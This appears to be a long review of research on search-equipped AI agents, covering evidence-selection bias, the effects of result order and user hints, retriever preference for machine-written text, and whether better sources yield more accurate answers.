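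Some reliance on a source's name is sensible for an agent that can't check every claim. Song and colleagues showed how a model could learn this reliance. They trained three small models on choices between products from made-up shops. When one shop's product was better in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time between equally good products. A model could learn to prefer government pages in the same way if they are more often right in its training data. That preference would help on average, but it would mislead the model when a government page is out of date or a lesser-known source has better evidence.

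## How does the course of a search tilt the evidence an agent reads?

The experiments on conflicting sources gave each model a fixed set of documents. A search agent assembles its own set, and what it reads early affects what it searches for next. A one-shot retriever has no such feedback, because it ranks the pool once and the model reads the top results. Suppose an agent's first page on fasting and diabetes warns about low blood sugar. The agent may search for that risk, open pages that confirm it, and stop before finding any of the trials that reported benefits. Another agent that started with one of those trials could reach the opposite conclusion, and both answers could cite their sources accurately.

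In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of divergence. They ran pairs of searches over the same documents with Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent. One search in each pair ranked supporting documents first, and the other ranked opposing documents first. Both searches began with the same query, but by the fourth round their queries differed in 64% of pairs, and the sequences of documents they had selected differed in 75%.

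### Measuring the tilt

Xiao and colleagues start from a fixed pool of *N* documents. Each document has an evidence score *Y* between −1, if it opposes a claim, and +1, if it supports it. The average score of the whole pool is the target. Evidence-selection bias is the gap between the average score of the *T* documents that the agent read and this target:

bias = (1/*T*) Σ *Y*(documents read) − (1/*N*) Σ *Y*(all documents)

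Suppose the pool contains ten studies of fasting, six favourable ones with a score of 0.5 and four unfavourable ones with a score of −0.5. The pool average is 0.1. An agent that reads three favourable studies and one unfavourable one gets an average of 0.25, so its bias is 0.15.

The researchers also tested a correction called CESS, which estimates the pool average from a single search. A model first predicts the score of every document in the pool, including those the agent never opens. CESS then adjusts the average prediction using the errors on the documents that the agent did open:

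estimate = average prediction + (1/*K*) Σ (*Y* − prediction) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

*K* is the maximum number of rounds, *p* is the probability that the agent would select that document, and *s* is the probability that the search would get that far. Errors on documents that the agent was unlikely to pick get more weight. In a pool of ten, an error on a document with a 50% chance of selection gets a weight of 0.2, and an error on one with a 5% chance gets a weight of 2. A few heavy weights can distort a short search, so CESS applies only about half of the adjustment.

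The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical studies from systematic reviews. It had 3,169 candidate studies and four rounds per search. The test with Open Deep Research used 216 searches on 36 claims from PERSPECTRUM, a collection of documents that support or undermine claims. The PERSPECTRUM figures below cover the first two documents in each search.

| Estimate of the pool average | MS2: average error | MS2: change when ranking reversed | PERSPECTRUM: average error | PERSPECTRUM: change when ranking reversed |
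|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Much of the error on PERSPECTRUM comes from reading only two documents. An agent that picked two at random from an evenly divided pool would miss the pool average by about 0.5. The change when the ranking is reversed is better evidence of a tilt, because both searches in a pair had the same starting point and the same random draws. The size of that change, though, depends partly on how strongly the researchers made the ranking favour one side.

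The correction cut error by 60% on PERSPECTRUM, but the case for it is weaker than that suggests, because predicting the scores without using the search at all did nearly as well. In a longer PERSPECTRUM test of up to ten rounds, guessing the same average for every question gave a smaller error than CESS (0.279 against 0.310). On MS2, CESS beat both the prediction and the plain average of the documents read, though applying the full adjustment gave a larger error than the plain average (0.189 against 0.174).

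CESS also requires the probability that the agent would select each document, which outsiders can't see in commercial assistants. If the agent had no chance of selecting some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single number. In a simulation where agents could reach only 3.6% of the pool on average, the range always contained the right value, but it would have covered almost the entire scale.

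Xiao and colleagues describe the pool average as a target for auditing, not as the truth about the question or a summary of the whole web. They weight every document equally by default. If seven of ten documents copy one press release, an agent that reads them in proportion has no evidence-selection bias, but it may still be wrong. The MS2 scores record only whether a study reported an increase or decrease in an outcome, not how large the change was or whether patients benefited.

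A successful correction gives both searches in a pair the same estimate, however different the documents the agent read, so it can't show how much the ranking influenced the agent. To measure influence, researchers have to change one part of the search and compare the results. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 further searches on MS2. Either the agent or chance selected the documents, and the search either ran for ten rounds or ended when the agent chose, usually after about five. In this experiment, the agent's selections tilted the evidence on a given question fairly consistently across three runs (0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfectly repeatable), while the effect of its stopping was closer to noise (0.10).

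### The first result

Which document comes first in the results can also change the final answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named the right person and two named someone else. The first page of results always showed one correct document, one incorrect document and one irrelevant document, and the researchers swapped the order of the correct and incorrect ones.

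Putting the wrong document first made the models 8 to 66 percentage points more likely to give the wrong name. The effect was clear for nine of the ten models. When the models received all five relevant documents in full, without having to search, the order made a detectable difference for only one of them, by 7.5 points.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, as Xiao and Yu acknowledge. A model given all the documents could count three on one side and two on the other. A searching agent had only three actions, enough to search once and open two pages, so it could easily end up with one document from each side and no good way to choose between them. Several models often declined to answer in that position, which was reasonable.

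*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, because the evidence is the same page in both conditions. Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated claim about sport in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find a Wikipedia page in search results, and in none when the same page was already in its prompt. In all 14 failures, the model had not opened any page.

Prominence can also affect how an agent treats an option it has already seen. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) moved one inferior product in a simulated online shop to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

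### Stopping too early or too late

In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the best of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. It succeeded in 90% of runs when the shop had no commercial steering. When the shop used sponsored placement, biased ranking and similar tactics, it stopped on the first page and failed in all 50 runs. Stopping after a few acceptable results is sensible when the first page is a fair sample, but a shop or search provider decides what goes there. Early stopping is also common without commercial pressure. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of the searches examined.

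Agents can also search for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents whose judgments they recorded recognised a failing tool's results as useless at least 97% of the time, yet most kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and stopped to answer only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it answered 114 correctly.

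An agent can persist with an unproductive line of search even when its search tool works. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of either ten earlier search steps that found nothing useful or ten equally long steps about unrelated matters. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search 87% of the time after the unrelated steps, but only 23.5% of the time after the unproductive ones. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of 4 to 17 percentage points. The results did not detectably differ when the record attributed the steps to another assistant instead of the model itself, so the models seem to have been following the content of the earlier work rather than defending their own effort.

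### When the user suggests an answer

A user's guess can redirect a search from the start. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the user asked who wrote a fictional work and suggested a wrong name, adding "but I'm not sure — can you check?" Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Six other models lost 15 to 44 points, for different reasons.

GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. The share of its searches that returned any fell from 76% to 21%, and the share of its queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool matched keywords, so repeating the name brought back pages that mentioned it. Qwen3-Next still retrieved opposing documents in most cases but opened them much less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them but still gave the wrong answer in 45% of those cases.

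The researchers then told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Main point of failure | Change in opening opposing evidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Retrieving it | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Retrieving it | +39.5 | +40.0 |
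| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | Opening it | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | After opening it | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | After opening it | +1.5 | +30.1 |

The instruction helped four of these models, but opening more opposing evidence didn't reliably make answers more accurate. MiniMax opened more of it and became less accurate, while GLM-5 improved a lot with almost no change in what it opened. Telling models to read at least one source for each candidate helped less, and it also made MiniMax less accurate.

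The design of the test may explain part of this. Each candidate had three supporting documents, with the right name in firsthand records from the time and the wrong one in later records, so a model that read both sides still had to recognise which records were better. These were exploratory tests on selected models, so they are weak evidence about which instruction suits which model.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) also found that two models made the same mistake in different ways. When given a wrong hint, Qwen3.5 named the hinted candidate in 10% of its answers, compared with 2% without a hint, and Nemotron did so in 21%, compared with 3%. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 searches that ended this way had retrieved the page with the right answer, but only three had opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron searches had retrieved it.

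### When the user states a priority

Asking an agent to focus on one aspect of a question seems to affect its searches much less than suggesting an answer does. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The prompt emphasized growth, resilience, or neither, and each agent ran each version six times.

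Two runs of the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 shared 41% of their search words on average when they had the same prompt, and 33% when they had different prompts. For the agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra, the figure was 43% in both cases. Neither agent's returned or cited sources differed detectably between prompts. But the Claude agent's sources varied so much from run to run, with two reports sharing only 5% on average, that six runs per prompt could easily have been too few to show a real difference. The prompt did have one specific effect. The Claude agent searched for, cited and relied on credit ratings in four of its resilience reports, and neither agent did so in any other report.

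The agents disagreed more about what the priority meant. Among the reports that ranked the companies on growth, as requested, the four from the OpenAI agent took risk into account and favoured Microsoft, while the two from the Claude agent looked at speed of growth and favoured Alphabet.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of personal details, *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* They changed one fact about the user at a time, such as whether someone planning a backpacking trip was male or female, and scored how clearly the agent's behaviour differed in the expected direction, with 1 as the maximum. Search and reading requests scored 0.15 and final recommendations 0.83. In an earlier exploratory test, agents looked into the same broad subquestions for both versions of the user in 363 of 390 comparisons. The two scores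 don't share a common scale, and language models did the labelling with little human checking, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, both studies suggest that users' priorities affect how an agent weighs its evidence more than which evidence it collects.

Agents may also infer priorities that the user never stated. In the shopping study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol received two preferences with no indication that either mattered more. In 86 of 100 runs, it bought the product that was best on the first-mentioned preference among those it had looked at.

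### Early and repeated evidence

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in products that write long research reports. It tested agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI and Salesforce on DeepHalluBench, a benchmark of 100 questions. The researchers chose most of the questions because two other agents had made many errors on them.

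The agents used far fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a search than of those they retrieved early. They also tended to neglect more of the useful evidence later, even when the quality of the results improved. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect. It may be partly harmless, because an agent that has already answered most of a question has less use for another relevant page.

They also grouped the retrieved passages by meaning and compared large groups with small ones of similar relevance. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. The researchers conclude that the agents prefer repeated evidence, which would fit the way models give in to repeated claims in documents they are given directly. But they counted a group as used if the agent drew on any passage in it. A group of ten passages has more chances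 to count as used than a group of two, so some of the gap would appear even if the agents had no preference for repetition.

Early errors can also lead to later ones. For the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that did so occurred in the first third of the search. But only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps, depending on the agent, built on an earlier false claim.

### Evidence not found and evidence not used

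An agent may answer wrongly because it never found the evidence or because it found the evidence but failed to use it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) calls the first problem a retrieval gap and the second a utilization gap, and attributes the first to the agents' queries rather than to the search tool. Follow-up queries may add less than expected. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding research papers, the first search supplied about two-thirds of the correct papers an agent saw. Later searches added few, and some narrowed to a subtopic and missed the rest.

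The right page can also appear in the results without the agent opening it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a question whose answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. The results included three of the four pages with the evidence, but the agent opened a list of the largest mosques instead and answered "Faisal Mosque".

Studies disagree about whether agents more often fail to find the evidence or fail to use it correctly. *SearchAuditor* (2026) found that agents never retrieved the decisive evidence in only 22.8% of failed searches. In 25.0%, the correct answer appeared word for word in text they had retrieved. Agents that searched more had fewer retrieval failures but more often mishandled the candidate answers or forgot part of the question.

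*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, to poor exploration early in the search. On another benchmark, GAIA, the figure was about 6%. The share depends on the type of question and on how failures are counted. Zhou and colleagues classify each failure by the earliest point at which the search could no longer recover. An agent that settled on the wrong candidate and later retrieved the right answer without noticing could therefore count as an exploration failure in their study and a failure to use evidence in the other study.

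One remedy is to have the agent list several directions, search each one separately, and compare the evidence before settling on an answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain came from running several independent searches. Planning the directions mainly reduced the number of tool calls, by about 29% compared with five full searches.

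## Do search systems favour machine-written text, and does that harm accuracy?

Running several independent searches helps less if the same retriever biases all of them. One possible bias is source bias, a search system's preference for machine-written text over human-written text of similar meaning. In the keynote summary *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, Potthast (2026) observes that language models favour generated text during retrieval. He expects RAG systems to retrieve more and more of it, but adds that such pages can be useful.

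### Testing with rewritten copies

Human-written and machine-written web pages differ in subject and quality, so comparing their ranks would not isolate the effect of who wrote them. For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues had language models rewrite every document in two collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (about 110,000 Wikipedia passages). The models saw only the text, not the search queries. The researchers then put both versions in one pool and checked which ranked higher.

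They scored the two versions separately, each time counting the other version as irrelevant, and compared the scores like this:

relative Δ = (human score − machine score) / [½ × (human score + machine score)] × 100%

A negative relative Δ means the machine version ranked higher. For example, the embedding retriever ANCE put the right human-written abstract first for 15.3% of SciFact queries and the machine version first for 24.7%. Dividing the difference, −9.4 points, by the average, 20.0, gives a relative Δ of −47%.

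All four embedding retrievers favoured the machine versions on both collections. Relative Δ ranged from −7% to −52% for the top result, but from −2% to −21% over the top five, probably because the human version often ranked just below the machine version. The reranker monoT5 favoured the machine versions more strongly, at −67% for the top result on SciFact. BM25, the keyword method, favoured the human versions of the same texts, at +24%, but showed no preference when ChatGPT rewrote them instead of Llama 2.

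The test works only if both versions mean the same thing. The researchers found that the two versions' embeddings usually had a similarity above 0.95, but this is weak evidence because changing a number in a text barely changes its embedding. People who didn't know which version was which also compared 50 pairs from each collection, and judged the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of cases. However, these judges were the researchers and their colleagues, and a rewrite can get a detail wrong and still be relevant.

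*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 16 collections and ten neural retrievers and rerankers. The relative Δ for the top result averaged −29.7% overall and −39.3% on a new set of questions about events from late 2023 and early 2024, which the rewriting model was unlikely to know about. BM25 averaged +22.0%, but only +5.3% when three collections that share the same passages are excluded. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) likewise describes the preferences of keyword methods as varying.

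### The perplexity explanation

The early explanation was that retrievers favour predictable text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *S* words or word pieces, its logarithm is:

log perplexity = −(1/*S*) Σ log P(*w*ₛ | context)

The result is 0.69 if the model gives each word a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gives each word a probability of one tenth. Dai and colleagues found that the machine-written versions had lower perplexity according to BERT, a language model that many retrievers are built on. They suggested that these retrievers represent predictable text more easily and so match it to queries better. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed this idea and claimed that retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity.

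### The direction depends on training data

The retrievers in the first study had also all been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested the same models at different stages of training to separate the effect of this training from that of the retriever itself. The table shows relative Δ for the top result from one of these models, Contriever.

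| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| Then MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Or then human-written passages from the test collection | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Or then machine-written versions of those passages | −57.1% | −49.7% |

Contriever favoured human-written text before it was trained on relevance labels. Its preference reversed depending on whether it was trained on human or machine versions of the same Wikipedia passages. Source bias is therefore not built into embedding retrievers, and it could grow if developers train future retrievers on increasingly machine-written web text.

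Xion and Nejdl also conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text, but their results are less consistent. After this training, four retrievers favoured machine-written text in seven of eight tests, but in three of the eight they favoured it less than they had before. Two of the four also became very poor at finding relevant documents, so Contriever provides better evidence.

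To test the perplexity explanation, the researchers attached a word-predicting component to each retriever to measure how predictable a passage was to that retriever. They then counted how often the more predictable version of a passage also got the higher relevance score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, it happened 42.2% of the time before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards. The added component came from the original BERT and may not suit a retriever changed by further training, but the result still counts against perplexity as the main cause.

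### What relevance labels teach

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how training creates the preference. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail collections. They measured preference as the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, giving higher positions more weight. A score of −0.10 means that machine-written text gets 55% of the weighted total and human-written text gets 45%.

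The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, with an average score of about −0.10. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed, and one of them, BCE, usually favoured human-written text. Three retrievers trained without labels favoured machine-written text in 16 of 42 combinations, which rose to 38 after they were trained on MS MARCO.

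In this kind of training, the retriever learns to score passages marked relevant above other passages. Ideally, it would learn only what makes a passage answer a query. But relevant passages often come from well-edited sources, so they also tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words. Machine-written versions differ from human ones in the same two ways.

Huang and colleagues show mathematically why a retriever would pick this up. If *m* is a passage's meaning and *a* its surface features, the score that best fits the training data for a query *q* is, apart from a constant:

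score = log [P₊(*m*|*q*) / P₋(*m*|*q*)] + log [P₊(*a*|*q*, *m*) / P₋(*a*|*q*, *m*)]

P₊ is the probability among relevant passages, and P₋ among the others. The second term would be zero if surface features carried no extra information about relevance. Suppose 60% of the relevant passages and 40% of the others are fluent, among passages with the same meaning. A fluent passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a clumsy one loses the same amount, although both answer the query equally well.

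The embeddings fit this account, since the average shift from a human passage to its machine version points in a similar direction to the average shift from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one. But the two features the researchers measured directly explain very little. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's score was between −0.02 and −0.03. Perplexity seems to be one weak signal among several, and the researchers don't claim to have identified the rest.

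Length is another of these signals, because retrievers tend to favour short passages and the machine versions in Cocktail are mostly shorter than the originals. When Huang and colleagues used machine versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the originals, the five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine-written text in 64 of 70 combinations, but less strongly, with their average score moving from about −0.10 to −0.05. A different model wrote the longer versions, so length may not account for the whole change. Still, the earlier tests probably overstated how much of the preference comes from machine writing itself.

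### Reducing the preference

Dai and colleagues had already reduced source bias by adding a penalty for it during training. Huang and colleagues instead changed which passages the retriever learned to score low. They used only passages that people had marked relevant to other queries, so the passages it learned to score high and low were similarly well edited. The average preference moved from −0.097 to −0.023, partly because opposite preferences on different collections cancelled out. Ignoring direction, it fell by half, from 0.099 to 0.050. The retriever also became slightly worse at ranking relevant documents, with its score on a standard measure falling from 0.493 to 0.475.

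Their other remedy needs no retraining. It takes the average shift from human to machine versions, scaled to length 1, as a direction *n*, and removes that direction from each passage's embedding *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*

The researchers estimated *n* from 1,100 pairs of passages in other collections. The correction left between 13% and 68% of the original average preference, depending on the retriever. On five collections it left 51%, whereas an earlier perplexity-based correction by Wang and colleagues left 65%. It also reduced the preference in 23 of 25 tests on text written by a different model, so the correction isn't specific to Llama 2's style.

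### Machine-written pages among citations

These laboratory tests used retrievers that anyone can download, and commercial search systems may behave differently. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews on queries about subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited machine-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for rank in the search results. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results, so a preference in the ordinary ranking can't be the whole explanation.

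An audit like this relies on software to identify machine-written pages, and errors in that software could create the pattern. If a detector tends to mislabel polished human writing, and Google tends to cite polished pages, machine-written pages will seem to have an advantage they don't have. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the machine text themselves.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. It labelled 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly machine-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The June share was 45.8% for questions comparing products, places or other named things, and 27.5% for more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The researchers work at a marketing firm. Their margins of error, about one percentage point either way, do not include the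 detector's mistakes. If GPTZero caught every machine-written page but wrongly flagged 10% of human ones, the true figure for January would be about 32%.

Even an accurate figure would not show that ChatGPT favours machine-written pages. Druck and Smith say that as many machine-written articles as human-written ones are now published, so a share of around 40% could reflect what is available. Showing a preference would require comparing that figure with the machine-written share of all the pages ChatGPT could have cited.

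A label can also bias a model towards human-written text. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers told three models who had written each document. The models could then favour those labelled as human-written when citing sources.

### From preference to accuracy

The rewriting tests show that some retrievers rank machine-written text higher, but they can't show that this makes answers worse. If both versions of an abstract give the same facts, an agent gets the same evidence from either. The human author loses a reader, which raises questions about fairness and who gets paid for writing. Accuracy suffers only if the higher-ranked machine-written pages are less reliable than the pages they displace.

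Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested the effect on answers directly. They collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They then added up to 20 pages per question written by GPT-5-nano, so that these made up as much as 67% of the pool. In one version, the model combined several of the Google pages into a new article, as a content farm might. In the other, it wrote pages from scratch and then replaced correct details with plausible false ones. The table shows the results with all 20 pages added.

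| Added pages | Ranking method | Share of top ten | Share of citations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined articles | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Combined articles | Language model | 80% | 82% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Misleading pages | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Misleading pages | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The combined articles came to dominate the search results, but the answers didn't become noticeably less accurate, probably mainly because the articles were better sources for these questions. Another language model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the original pages, perhaps because an article that merges several pages is more likely to include the answer. The articles also contained keywords chosen to help them rank, so source bias alone doesn't explain why they dominated.

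Yu and colleagues treat the 2.6-point fall to 65.6% as evidence that misleading pages reduce accuracy, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. When a language model ranked the pages, almost no misleading ones reached the top ten, yet accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0% as the researchers added pages. Much of the fall could therefore be chance. The misleading pages were also not designed to deceive the ranking method, though a determined outsider's pages might be.

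The other fear is a loop in which assistants retrieve articles based on their own earlier answers. Druck and Smith simulated this by asking a model a question ten times, turning one or more of its answers into articles, adding those to its sources and repeating. They counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named the same things or, for general questions, when every pair they checked said essentially the same thing. The answers had collapsed by the end of 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, but didn't collapse when they added no such articles.

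In one set of simulations with GPT-5.2, the share of questions comparing named things that had collapsed rose from 3% to 23% after the model's own article replaced just one source. The models also cited their own articles more than the original pages, even when the researchers accounted for quality. Luck partly determined which answers survived. When the question was about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at first but in none by the tenth round.

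The simulations left out new human-written pages, which would probably slow the loop. They also excluded questions with a single correct answer, because identical answers to those are desirable. They therefore measure lost variety rather than lost accuracy. A loop could still spread errors if an assistant gave a wrong date, someone published it, and the assistant later retrieved that page as support. Several such pages would look like independent sources in agreement, and models whose answers are easily changed by repeated claims would be especially likely to repeat the error.

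## Do better sources make answers more truthful?

People who worry about machine-written pages assume that better sources lead to more accurate answers. A convincing test would change an agent's sources, keep the question and the model the same, and check whether the answers were correct. The experiments with planted false documents did this for bad sources, but there is less evidence about whether choosing better pages from the real web makes answers more accurate.

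### Turning search off

The simplest comparison is between answers with and without web sources. Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts. They then reran each model with search disabled on the prompts where it had chosen to search. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the factual accuracy of the answers on a five-point scale.

| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy on other prompts |
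|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search raised the scores of three models by 0.5 to 0.7 points and lowered Claude's by 0.12. Claude searched on more prompts than any other model, so it may have looked up many things it already knew. But Grok searched almost as often and still improved. Claude's answers also became more complete with search (3.47, up from 3.30), and a more complete answer has more chances to include an error.

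All four models scored highest on the prompts they answered without searching. Those prompts were probably easier, so this doesn't show that a model's memory is more accurate than the web.

The main weakness of the comparison is the judge. Three people checked 30 of the answers, and the judge's accuracy rating was within one point of their median rating 67% of the time. Two people picking ratings at random would be that close 52% of the time. Random errors mostly average out over hundreds of prompts, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for cautious answers, would not. Such a bias could easily have caused Claude's small loss, but the larger gains are more convincing.

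This is fairly good evidence that search usually helps, but it only compares answers with and without web sources, so it can't show whether better pages would have helped more.

### A test on the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, looked at why answers fail. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six regional BBC News services. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data.

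Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

Disabling search lowered the accuracy of the five models tested by between 31 and 46 percentage points on the questions from the US and Canada service. Grok 4 fell from about 97% to 51%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

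The researchers then had three language models classify the 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. These retrieval problems made up 71.5% of the errors. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source, and 8.2% from overriding the evidence with the chatbot's own reasoning or beliefs. The classification is rough, since all three language models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

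Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is retrieval, not reasoning. That is plausible, but the test's design favours this result. Each question asked for a detail from a particular article, and the right answer was whatever the article said. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language sources put them at 10–12%. A chatbot that answered 10–12% had used the wrong source for the question, but the test didn't establish which figure was true. Questions that required combining several sources would probably have produced more reasoning errors.

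"Retrieval" here also covers the model's own queries and choice of pages, so a better search index would not prevent all of these errors.

Accuracy was 79.3% on questions from the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% on the other five. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. When they answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. Search also helped less in Hindi. Disabling it lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 15 points, about half the drop on the US and Canada questions.

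These results fit the idea that poorer sources lead to poorer answers, but the questions differed between languages. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots found harder in every language. But Hindi still scored lower when the researchers compared only education questions. They also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have returned more English pages than a user in India would get.

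Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% of the questions correctly without ever citing the BBC, which published the original articles, presumably by finding the same facts elsewhere. Citing sources more often didn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy.

A chatbot with good search can also give a wrong answer if the question contains an error. The researchers changed one detail in some of the English questions, so that the correct response was to choose "Insufficient information to answer". Four models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

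### Swapping the search tool

The news test recorded which errors followed from poor retrieval, but it didn't vary the quality of the search. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied it in *SourceBench* by pairing two versions of DeepSeek-3.2, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't, with two commercial search tools, Tavily and Gensee. They then scored the pages each pairing cited on eight criteria, including relevance and authority.

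| Model | Source score with Tavily | Source score with Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| With reasoning | 75.8 | 74.1 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that a good search tool can substitute for reasoning and even outperform it. But their experiment measured the quality of the sources, not the accuracy of the answers. Unsurprisingly, one model cited better pages when it had a better search tool, but the reasoning model's sources scored slightly lower with the supposedly better tool.

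The claim that search outperformed reasoning depends on a difference of 0.2 points between the top two pairings. Even that difference is doubtful, because the order reverses if the eight published scores are weighted the way the paper weights its main results. The model without reasoning then scores 85.4 and the one with it scores 85.6. The paper's senior author is also affiliated with the company that makes Gensee.

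The same paper does compare sources with answers across nine AI systems. GPT-5 had the highest source score and also gave the most correct answers on HotpotQA, the set of two-article Wikipedia questions. The correlation between the two scores is 0.77 across all nine systems (1 would be perfect), but only 0.30 without GPT-5. The source scores also cover many kinds of query, while these answer scores cover only HotpotQA.

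These systems differ in much more than their sources. A more capable model may both choose better pages and reason better about them, so even a stronger correlation would be weak evidence that better sources make answers more truthful.

### Asking for credible sources

Developers can also tell an agent what kind of source to prefer. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a June 2025 engineering post in which Anthropic describes building a research system with a lead agent that directs several others. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms over more authoritative but lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Content farms are sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank well in searches. Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to its prompts, which it says "helped resolve this issue".

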